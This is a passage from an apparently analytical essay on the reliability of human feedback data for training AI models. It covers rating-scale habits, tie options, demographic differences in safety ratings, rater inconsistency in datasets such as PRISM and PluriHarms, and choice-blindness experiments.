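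Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's recommendation beat a randomly chosen film in 78% of comparisons, but RLHF gave some people's favourites no probability. The proportional method won only 60% of comparisons, but it gave every film at least 49% of the probability its share of first-choice votes would justify. An adjustable setting moves the system between these extremes. At one intermediate setting, a group that misreported its preferences could raise its favourite film's probability by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 points under RLHF.

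Proportional probabilities protect minorities from being ignored, but they don't reflect need. A student who depends on the grant would hear about it only 40% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues offer an alternative that maximises average benefit while limiting how much any group can lose. This alternative could require the assistant to include the grant, but applying it requires a measure of each group's losses, which comparisons don't provide.

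Kim and colleagues' method also assumes that every rater has a strict ranking, so its results retain the errors that forced choice introduces. Copying a randomly chosen rater's answer would have the same problem on question 10 of the kidney pilot.

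## Safety ratings from different groups of raters

Proportional probabilities and separate reward models both rely on each group's answers being a fair record of what its members want. That requires measurement invariance, so that people with the same view are equally likely to give a particular answer whichever group they belong to:

P(answer | view, group 1) = P(answer | view, group 2)

A question shows differential item functioning when people who hold the same view tend to answer it differently depending on their group. This is hard to detect because researchers can't observe people's views directly. A gap between two groups' answers may arise because they hold different views, or because the question works differently for groups with the same views.

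One cause is that raters can interpret the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Education may affect which meaning comes to mind. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), people with postgraduate degrees were more likely than others to ask for truthfulness from AI, and less likely to ask for helpfulness or politeness.

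Asking the same rater twice doesn't reveal this problem, since someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a real difference in values may call for personalised models, while a difference in how raters read the question calls for a better question.

### Equal views, unequal answers

Suppose two groups look at the same 100 AI-generated images and see the same amount of harm in each, with the amounts spread evenly from 0 to 10 across the images. The first group calls an image unsafe if its harm is above 5 and the second if it is above 7, so the first marks 50 images as unsafe and the second marks 30. An analyst would conclude that the second group is more tolerant of harm, although the groups differ only in where they think the word "unsafe" starts to apply.

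Comparisons avoid this problem, because both groups would agree about which of any two images is worse. But a tie option adds another cut-off, the smallest difference that a rater thinks worth reporting. The next table applies Rao and Kupper's formula to two groups that both value answer A 1 point above answer B. The first group has the same threshold as the raters in the earlier example (θ = 2), and the second calls ties more readily (θ = 5).

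| | θ = 2 | θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 57.6% | 35.2% |
| Choose B | 15.5% | 6.9% |
| Call a tie | 26.9% | 57.9% |
| A's share if the analyst drops ties | 78.8% | 83.7% |
| A's share if each tie is half a vote for each answer | 71.0% | 64.2% |

The group that reports more ties appears to favor A more if the analyst drops the ties, and less if the analyst splits them. Forced choice doesn't solve this, since raters who pick at random when they see a tie produce the same shares as the last row.

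### Habits in using a scale

Some people use a rating scale in the same way whatever the question, which survey researchers call a response style. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), for example, listeners in Japan, Argentina and Italy each gave 36 ratings to music that an AI model had produced from prompts about tastes. The average rating was 2.69 in Japan, 1.98 in Argentina and 1.97 in Italy. Japanese listeners chose an end of the scale 26% of the time, compared with 48% in Argentina and 47% in Italy.

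The researchers then restated each rating relative to that listener's own average and spread, and most of the gap between countries disappeared. The remaining differences were more specific. For instance, music for "sour" had the strongest association with anger, disgust and fear in Japan. However, this correction would also erase a real difference if Japanese listeners heard more in all of the music.

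Response styles don't always depend on demographics. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) examined whether people treat the steps on a survey scale as equally large. Most did, or deviated only mildly, and the deviations had little to do with respondents' social or demographic traits. This is compatible with one group giving higher ratings overall, since its members can still treat the steps as equal.

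### Measuring how groups respond to severity

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, looked for differences in safety ratings between groups of raters. Their main dataset contains AI-generated images and the prompts used to generate them. Crowd raters scored each image from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Five trained raters also judged each image as safe or unsafe, following written guidelines. On average, about four of the five agreed.

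The crowd raters came in nearly equal numbers from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, five ethnic groups and three generations. The paper prints 35 individual ratings for one image, which came from the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory". The women's ratings average 2.8 and the men's 2.1. The women may have seen more harm in the image, or they may have used higher numbers for the same level of harm.

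Mishra and colleagues developed two measures of how well a group's scores follow severity. For their monotonic precision area, call it the ordering score, they take all the images to which a group gave a particular score and calculate the share that the trained raters judged unsafe. If higher scores mean more harm, this share should rise at every step. Each score s then earns

Y(s) = sum over i from 0 to s − 1 of [share(s) − highest share among scores 0 to i]

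The ordering score is the sum of Y over all five scores, divided by its maximum, which is 6 on this scale. Shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% give 0.67. Shares of 10%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 90% give only 0.53, because the share doesn't change between scores 1 and 3.

The weighted recall area, or separation score, is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe image gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen safe one. Ties count as zero, so a group that often gives two images the same rating does worse, even if it never rates a safe image above an unsafe one. Someone who chose uniformly at random among the five ratings would get 0.40.

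### Which groups differed

Each cell gives the ordering score, then the separation score, both measured against the trained raters. The uncertainty is about ±0.01.

| Group | Sexual images | Violent images | Biased images |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 / 0.64 | 0.31 / 0.54 | 0.21 / 0.51 |
| Black | 0.44 / 0.65 | 0.26 / 0.51 | 0.21 / 0.48 |
| South Asian | 0.43 / 0.65 | 0.25 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.52 |
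| East Asian | 0.41 / 0.66 | 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.19 / 0.51 |
| Latinx | 0.34 / 0.62 | 0.29 / 0.55 | 0.21 / 0.54 |
| Generation X | 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.28 / 0.54 | 0.29 / 0.52 |
| Millennials | 0.41 / 0.67 | 0.31 / 0.53 | 0.20 / 0.48 |
| Generation Z | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.29 / 0.53 | 0.21 / 0.51 |
| Women | 0.44 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.53 | 0.24 / 0.51 |
| Men | 0.41 / 0.66 | 0.28 / 0.51 | 0.24 / 0.46 |

The kind of image mattered more than who rated it. Every group ordered sexual images better than biased ones, by at least 0.13. The largest gap between ethnic groups was 0.11, between White and Latinx raters on sexual images. The gap between Generation X and millennials on those images was about as large.

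Across the 30 smaller groups, Latinx and East Asian raters consistently had the lowest ordering scores, but they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as others did. As scores from East Asian raters as a whole rose from 1 to 3, the trained raters were not consistently more likely to have called the image unsafe. The low ordering score for Latinx raters seems to depend on sexual images, since they had the second-highest ordering score on violent ones.

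When Mishra and colleagues used the rest of the crowd as the standard instead of the trained raters, Black raters' scores became the lowest on both measures. The researchers suggest that the crowd may collectively miss harms that a historically marginalised group perceives, while the guidelines may have covered them.

Another of their results supports this reading. Black raters agreed with each other more than with everyone else (0.257 against 0.230 on an agreement index), and they were the only ethnic group for which this pattern remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A shared view of harm would produce that kind of agreement and careless answers wouldn't, though a shared way of using the scale might also produce it.

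The second dataset has 107,620 online comments that people rated for toxicity, also from 0 to 4. The groups combined age, sexuality and the importance of religion, and the standard was again the rest of the crowd. Religious and LGBTQ+ raters had lower ordering scores, and people aged 18 to 24 had the highest scores overall. The comments came from sites where young people are especially active, so younger raters may have understood the slang better.

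### What a low score can mean

These measures can't distinguish differences in raters' values from differences in how they use the rating scale. In a simulation, Mishra and colleagues lowered some raters' scores without changing how those raters perceived the items. The ordering score barely changed, but the separation score fell. Raters who used the numbers above 0 sparingly and at random for severe items showed the opposite pattern. A real group's low score on these measures could come from either habit or from a different idea of what is harmful.

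The researchers say that no purely statistical method can explain why groups differ, and they recommend adding qualitative work. They also warn against using the scores to exclude groups, but they suggest picking the most responsive raters *within* each group. If the written guidelines set the standard, this would favour raters who already agree with the guidelines, and could remove the disagreement that a diverse panel was recruited to provide.

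### Do the differences reach AI models?

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, asked whether AI models judge harmful content more like some people than others. They tested four small open models on four datasets, but only one dataset was demographically balanced enough to compare groups. They built a profile of each model from its "ghost predictions", the labels that no human rater had given. They measured how close each rater's profile was to the model's and counted how many members of each group were in the closest quarter.

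If demographics made no difference, the figure would be about 25% for every group. When the model's profile came from one of the other three datasets, the figure was about 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and 21–22% for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. These men were the largest group, with 169 raters, so a shortage of raters doesn't explain the result. Lai and colleagues suspect that the text used to train the models underrepresents African views of what is offensive.

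They take the near-identical figures across models and datasets as a sign that the pattern is robust, but the figures may not be fully independent. Those for African men are all multiples of 1/676, and 676 is four times 169, which suggests that each comparison pooled human profiles built with all four models. When model and raters came from the same dataset, the figure for African men ranged from 13% to 27%, and African men were the most distant group for only two of the four models. The profiles also depend on the numbers people gave, so groups that hold the same opinions but use the rating scale differently could appear to disagree.

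Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found much more stability. They asked 550 people to choose between two courses of action in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit it to a team with the same worry. Raters could also answer "About the same", and did so 7% of the time. The researchers counted each of these answers as half a vote for each action.

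The researchers then compared how often each group chose the action that showed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. Excluding categories with only a few dozen ratings, groups defined by nationality, age or gender differed by at most six percentage points. The largest gap was on empathy, where people aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% for those aged 45 to 54.

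This is reassuring about average opinions, but groups could still disagree about particular dilemmas in ways that cancel out. It also gives little information about the neutral option, because the paper doesn't report its use by group. Suppose 42% of a group's decided raters choose the empathetic action. If 7% of the group's answers are neutral and count as half-votes, the group's figure is 42.6%. If 21% are neutral, it is 43.7%, so even a large difference in the use of the neutral option would barely change the figure.

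Other studies suggest that the link between demographics and ratings depends on the task. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) tested five datasets and found that demographics predicted ratings least well for the safety of AI conversations and better for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) found no significant effect of location, language or experience on whether people preferred safer answers, but with 57 participants it could easily have missed one.

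By contrast, *Whose Preferences?* (2024) found that age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity affected how people compared two sentences for content moderation. Models trained on different groups' answers also differed in accuracy. The groups even disagreed about what the *average American* would say. Since everyone was estimating the same person's opinion, the raters' own values can't fully explain that disagreement.

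### Telling values from the instrument

One way to find out why groups answer differently is to have them rate a shared set of anchor items. If one group scores every anchor half a point lower, that suggests it uses a different cut-off, and an analyst can adjust for it. If the groups differ only on certain items, a general difference in cut-off can't be the reason. The anchors need to be items on which there is independent reason to expect the groups to agree. Otherwise the adjustment could remove a real difference in values.

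The Measuring Hate Speech corpus comes closest to this design. Over 11,000 people rated about 50,000 social media comments on ten questions, and *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 ratings, that formed the basis of the scale. The corpus's creators used a model in which

log(P(rating k) / P(rating k − 1)) = h − d − s − t

Here h is the comment's hatefulness, d is how extreme the question is (a comment must be more hateful to get a high rating for genocide than for disrespect), s is the rater's reluctance to give high ratings, and t is specific to the step between the two ratings. If one rater's s is 1 higher than another's, their odds of giving the higher of the two ratings are 2.7 times lower. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) reports a reliability of 94% for the estimates of s.

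Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, accounted for raters' general strictness so they could look for differences that depended on the comment. Raters were more likely than others to see elements of hate speech in comments that targeted their own racial group, even after the model allowed for how hateful each comment was. A habit of giving high ratings wouldn't explain this, because it would have affected comments about every group. These raters may have recognised hostility that others missed, or taken it more seriously. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid calling the difference bias because there is no agreed correct answer to measure it against.

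Factor analysis across groups needs several questions about the same quality. It models each answer as a + b × view + error, where "view" is the rater's underlying view of that quality, and tests whether a and b are the same in every group. If b differs, the question reflects the underlying view more strongly in one group than in another. If a differs, people in different groups who hold the same view give different answers on average, so comparing the groups' averages is misleading.

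Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, used multi-group factor analysis to study how hate-speech ratings related to raters' age and personality. They drafted 39 questions that distinguished, for example, threatening violence from insulting people's dignity. Two raters who both call a post hateful may be reacting to different things, and a single yes-or-no label would hide that difference. The study had only 170 raters and used one hateful post and one neutral post, so it is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about age.

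Interviews can show how people understood a question. Sang and Stanton interviewed seven researchers with experience of hate speech, but not the raters. Mishra and colleagues cite a companion study of how people from different backgrounds understand "safety" when they rate AI images.

Most of this work concerns ratings of harmful content. None of the accounts of the main preference datasets described earlier, including InstructGPT's and Chatbot Arena's, reports using anchor items or cross-group factor analysis to check that groups understood the comparison the same way.

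### Who answers "tie"

One study has directly measured how often different groups call a tie between AI answers. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who work for Prolific, used the company's platform to recruit 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each person chose a topic, talked to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns, and then answered five questions with "A", "B" or "tie".

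| Question | Ties, ages 18–34 | Ties, ages 55 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Which model was better overall? | 9.7% | 12.5% |
| Which did the task and reasoned better? | 32% | 39% |

Every age group called a tie on communication style 17–20% of the time, which is evidence that older people aren't just more willing to call ties in general. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older users find it harder to tell models apart on usefulness, perhaps because they have different ideas about what AI should do.

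Another possible explanation is that one age group saw more closely matched pairs of models than the other. The software chose pairs separately for each demographic group, favouring those whose winner was hard to predict, and Lee found that ties are much more common between closely matched chatbots. The topics also differed, because participants picked their own.

Petrova and colleagues also compared tie rates by ethnicity and politics. For some combinations of the two, the tie rate differed from what their separate effects would predict, by up to 8.5 percentage points in Britain. However, some British groups were very small. For example, only 26 comparisons came from Black supporters of Reform UK.

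Petrova and colleagues' statistical model gives each question its own tendency towards ties but assumes that this tendency is the same for every group. If older people do have a higher threshold for stating a preference, the model will wrongly count some of their extra ties as evidence that they see the chatbots as closer in quality. Petrova and colleagues also ran a factor analysis in a pilot study with 514 people, but they pooled all the participants, so the analysis can't show whether "task performance" means the same thing to 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds.

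The age gap would have only a small effect on a dataset of overall verdicts. For task performance, if the youngest and oldest groups supplied equal numbers of comparisons and a developer dropped the ties, about 47% of the remaining labels would come from the oldest group.

The tie rate was much higher on the question about trust, ethics and safety, where raters across all ages called a tie 65% of the time. Petrova and colleagues think ordinary conversations may rarely reveal differences in safety. Forced choice would have turned those ties into strict preferences about which model was safer.

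## The same rater asked twice: PRISM and PluriHarms

Comparing groups' answers to a question assumes that their members already have views on it. One way to check is to ask the same person again. Someone with a settled view should give roughly the same answer, while someone who made up an answer the first time may give a different one.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such repeats in two public datasets and concluded that many answers in human feedback may not express preferences at all. The paper's first title called measuring preferences "a social science problem" because pollsters and psychologists have studied it for sixty years.

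### Four kinds of answer

Their scheme starts with the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion. People may give one to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after comparing the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers were only weakly related, as if many people had picked at random.

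A constructed preference is one that a person works out on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people form many of their preferences this way. When they do, the wording of the question can change their answer. For example, people judge a treatment differently when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die.

The third kind, the measurement artefact, comes from a fault in the process, such as a rater misreading the scale. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and under different wordings, fits the person's other views and predicts what they do.

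Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to drop non-attitudes, ask more carefully where people construct their preferences, repair the instrument or screen the raters where the instrument produces artefacts, and train on genuine preferences.

### Two scores for the same greeting

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to AI models and score the answers on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The software recorded each position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number to the rater.

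Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of nearly identical prompts from the same person and counted a pair as a conflict if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. They report conflicts in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%).

More than half of these weren't contradictions. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 pairs, but the AI's answers were identical in only 65. PRISM's raters saw up to four models' answers to the same opening prompt, so they had good reason to score them differently. An appendix reports a conflict rate of 55% in a pool of nearly 44,000 pairs. If the researchers matched those pairs by prompt alone, that rate would also count different scores for different answers as conflicts.

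Requiring the same prompt, answer and model left 44 conflicts, which the researchers sorted by hand.

| Kind of answer | Conflicts | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 |
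| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection | 63, 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the conflicts by whether they could imagine a real preference about the content. They couldn't for greetings and thanks, so they classed all 18 conflicts over such exchanges as non-attitudes. This pattern follows largely from how they assigned the categories, though they see it as support for them. They also examined only conflicts, so the 57% isn't the share of non-attitudes among all answers.

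Some of the repeats may also have been rated on the same occasion. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM showed raters two answers from the same model, and two short replies can easily be identical. One of the 44 conflicts is over a reply to a user's thanks for investment advice, and another is over an offer to change the subject during a discussion of slavery. It seems unlikely that anyone typed the same message in two such conversations and got the same reply. If the two copies were side by side, the rater may have scored them differently because the task seemed to require picking a winner.

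### The same request in different words

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's scores for similar prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (35.7%).

All 673 cases come from just seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful in four of those pairs. In one pair, one prompt asks how a school records pupils' grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps about them. By the appendix's definitions, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases are ones where the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

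The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged the two prompts equally harmful.

| What both prompts ask about | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

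For the app, many raters gave the two versions very different scores, but the differences almost cancelled out, so they could be only noise. For the reactor, the average score differed by 15 points between the versions, and one rater gave the first version 100 and the second 0. The second version describes the aim as maximising power output, which may have made it sound like ordinary engineering. More raters wouldn't remove a shift in the average like that, so the reactor question shows measurement bias.

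Three pairs are too few to show how common either problem is. "Equally harmful" is also open to dispute, since, for instance, only the second app prompt asks for detailed steps. In a follow-up survey of 15 people with two pairs of reworded prompts, the wording clearly shifted the average for one pair but not for the other.

### Less consistent, more lenient

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores that were about 13 points lower on average than those of the more consistent half. If their inconsistency were only noise around a shared view, the two averages would be the same. Counting all raters equally therefore gives a more lenient result than counting only the more consistent half, and collecting more answers from the same mix of people won't close the gap.

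The measure behind this result isn't based on repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected if the same number of the rater's scores were picked at random

A rater who scores every privacy prompt 80 gets a 0 for that theme, and one whose privacy scores vary as much as their scores overall gets a 1.

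But prompts on one theme can deserve different scores. Li and colleagues wrote prompts at 11 levels of harm, from benign to unambiguously harmful. A rater who gives the question about school grades 30 and the one about pupils' personal details 50 gets a higher inconsistency score for noticing the difference. The 13-point gap may therefore partly reflect that people who judge a prompt by its topic are stricter than people who judge it by its details.

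Careless scoring could also contribute. Someone who moves the slider at random will average about 50, which looks lenient if careful raters average higher. Random error can therefore push an average in one direction on a scale with fixed ends.

To see whether the gap affects decisions, the researchers simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority whether each prompt was harmful (a score above 50). They report that filtering out the less consistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But in their appendix, panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half reversed 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, in which case filtering out the less consistent raters flipped only about 11%.

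### Whom a filter would remove

Removing inconsistent raters would be clearly unfair if they came mostly from one group. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether sex, race, age, education, income, politics, religion or several psychological traits predicted inconsistency, and found that these factors explained almost none of it. With 97 raters, they could have missed small effects, but the result is evidence against the idea that some groups answer much more carelessly than others.

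In the statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the variation that the traits leave unexplained, while lasting differences between raters account for only about a tenth. Improving the questions on difficult themes might therefore help more than removing raters.

A filter would still change whose views count, because it would mostly remove people who see less harm. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower harm scores, but all the traits they measured together explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. So the excluded raters would be more alike in their views on harm than in their backgrounds. A developer could check the demographics of the remaining panel, find them unchanged, and still train a more restrictive model.

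That might be the right outcome if the consistent raters judge harm better. Ghafouri and colleagues don't show that these raters do, and they say nobody yet knows whether filtering on such measures improves a reward model.

### Changing your mind about a kidney

All of this is indirect evidence about forced choice, because a slider lets a rater give two options the same score. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring is harder than comparing and adds noise. A rater might score the same two answers 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 the next, yet choose the same one both times.

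*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested choices directly by asking people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session repeated the same six pairs of patients among dozens of new ones. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their details to make the repeats hard to spot. They analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

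In the second study, three of the repeated pairs had an obvious answer, and raters gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three pairs that divided raters, 12–14% of answers differed from the rater's usual one. The published averages and spreads imply that two answers by the same person to one of these pairs would differ about 17–20% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 raters never changed an answer.

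People changed their answers most often when their other choices suggested they valued the two patients almost equally. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this. If someone picks patient A 86% of the time, the model gives A a score 1.8 higher than B, so a person who sometimes changes their answer can still have a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such variation can reveal a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. But a developer who asks only once gets one answer and can't tell an 86% preference from a 100% one.

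Boerstler and colleagues point out that inconsistent answers can also come from a stable view. A rater who always thinks that two patients have an equal claim may pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, because the question doesn't allow a tie. A consistency check would treat that rater like someone with no opinion. With a "flip a coin" option, the rater could give the same answer both days.

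The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, only about 6 percentage points more than models of different people. Fitting errors explain part of the disagreement, since models of a simulated rater who followed fixed rules agreed only 88–89% of the time.

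*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is a larger follow-up by some of the same researchers. Its 404 raters passed every attention check and completed three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair.

Answers were less stable among people who took more of the patients' features into account. A filter for stability could therefore remove raters *because* they weigh many considerations, and keep those who apply one simple rule. It would also remove people whose answers are hard to predict. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group.

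Some raters came to rely on fewer features over the two weeks, perhaps because they grew tired or because they worked out what mattered to them. Their later answers are better than their early ones if they were learning, but worse if they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which happened and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

There is less evidence about choices between AI answers. In a test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called the answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". In some of the remaining cases, they may have switched to "about the same", which the scale allowed. With only ten people, the difference between strong and slight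 preferences could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless kept only the clear preferences, 291 of 821 judgements, for their reward model, much as Anthropic left out its raters' weakest preferences.

### Defending the answer you rejected

Raters may also fail to notice when someone swaps their choice for the option they rejected, which psychologists call choice blindness. In the original experiments, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and most didn't notice when the researchers handed them the other photograph.

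In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people each make 20 comparisons between AI answers from Anthropic's dataset. After some of the comparisons, a new page showed the selected answer and asked for a written reason. On four trials per person, the page showed the *rejected* answer instead, under a heading that labeled it as the rater's choice. In 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), the rater wrote a reason without mentioning that anything was wrong.

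In 69 cases (34.5% of the swaps), the reason still fitted the answer the rater had originally chosen, which suggests that the rater remembered something about it. In 71 cases the reason was too vague to fit either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". Raters praised something specific to the answer they had rejected in only 42 cases (21%). It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 91% of the preferences were empty.

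To notice a swap, raters also had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts had seemed better, because the page showed only one answer, without a label. Some may have noticed and kept quiet, and 40% of raters showed some awareness of the swaps, either at the time or in a questionnaire afterwards. The swaps came after the choices, so they aren't evidence of whether the original labels were right.

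The experiment does show that written reasons are a poor check on a label. Some developers ask raters to explain their choices as quality control, but people can write a plausible explanation for an answer they rejected, so an explanation doesn't prove that the rater preferred the answer.

### Could it all be inattention?

Inattention might explain why these raters were inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, and that inconsistency varied with the content and wording. This reply is weak for PRISM, where someone who scores the same "Hello" exchange 10, 50 and 100 may well be moving the slider without thinking.

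The evidence against carelessness is stronger for the kidney choices. Boerstler and colleagues dropped every session in which a rater failed an attention check, and in the second study they asked people to confirm each choice. People went back to change a repeated choice less than 2% of the time, so misclicks explain little. On the divisive pairs, answers that went against a rater's usual choice also took longer (for one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1), whereas careless clicking would usually be faster.

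How stable ratings are probably also depends on the kind of judgement. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that people's ratings of how similar two AI answers were stayed stable when they rated them again after a substantial delay and in reversed order. Judging similarity is a more descriptive task than judging who deserves a kidney.

### Does it average out?

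Many developers would accept that individual answers are unreliable but expect the errors to cancel out. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in AI answers, partly supports this expectation. It repeatedly split its human comparisons into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each half. The reliability was about 0.97 out of 1, so the overall result hardly depended on which answers it used.

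Splitting the data detects noise but not measurement bias, which would push both halves in the same direction.

Random errors can also turn into a bias during training. Wu reversed a random share of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained small reward models on them. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer might not notice. With half of the labels reversed, the data contained no information about which answer people preferred, yet the trained model tended to score longer answers higher, with a correlation of 0.39 between its ranking and length. Larger models may be less sensitive to noise. The larger of Wu's two models needed about twice as many reversed labels before its average score gap halved.

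A more technical objection is that developers can model the errors. They could give each rater a reliability parameter k, for instance, and use

P(A chosen) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(r_A − r_B)))

A rater with a low k gives answers that are closer to random, so they affect the scores less. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer models of this kind could fit much of the inconsistency. But they reply that one parameter can't separate people with no opinion from people whose opinion depends on the wording, and that the two cases need different remedies.

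Such a parameter would also miss the error that matters most for forced choice, which is mistaking a consistent tie-break for a strict preference. Suppose a rater thinks one extra drink shouldn't count against a patient, but always uses it to break the tie. That rater gives the same answer every time, so the model would assign a high k and give the answers more weight. The nearly unanimous forced answers to question 10 of the kidney pilot could have been stable on a retest, even though most raters who had the coin option used it. Repeating questions identifies raters who waver, but showing that a steady answer isn't a strict preference requires changing the instrument, for example by adding a tie option.

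### What checking would cost

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that repeating a small sample of items is enough to find the least reliable raters, whereas asking everything twice would double the cost. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each at $0.50 an item. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 judgements and raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250. Adding reworded questions brings the extra cost to as much as 25%, and a full study with delayed retests and interviews would add at least 50%.

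The suggested minimum of 15–20 repeats per rater gives only a rough estimate. If a developer removes everyone who repeats fewer than 70% of their choices, a rater whose true rate is 80% has about a 9% chance of being removed after 20 repeats. The five raters in the example would see 100 repeats each, which makes wrongful removal much less likely. A site like Chatbot Arena can't check individuals this way because its average visitor votes fewer than three times.

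Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest giving inconsistent raters less weight instead of removing them, and reviewing flagged cases before excluding anyone. They advise developers to offer an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option that raters can use without penalty. This option is easy to add, and it lets raters report the uncertainty that repeated questions are meant to uncover.
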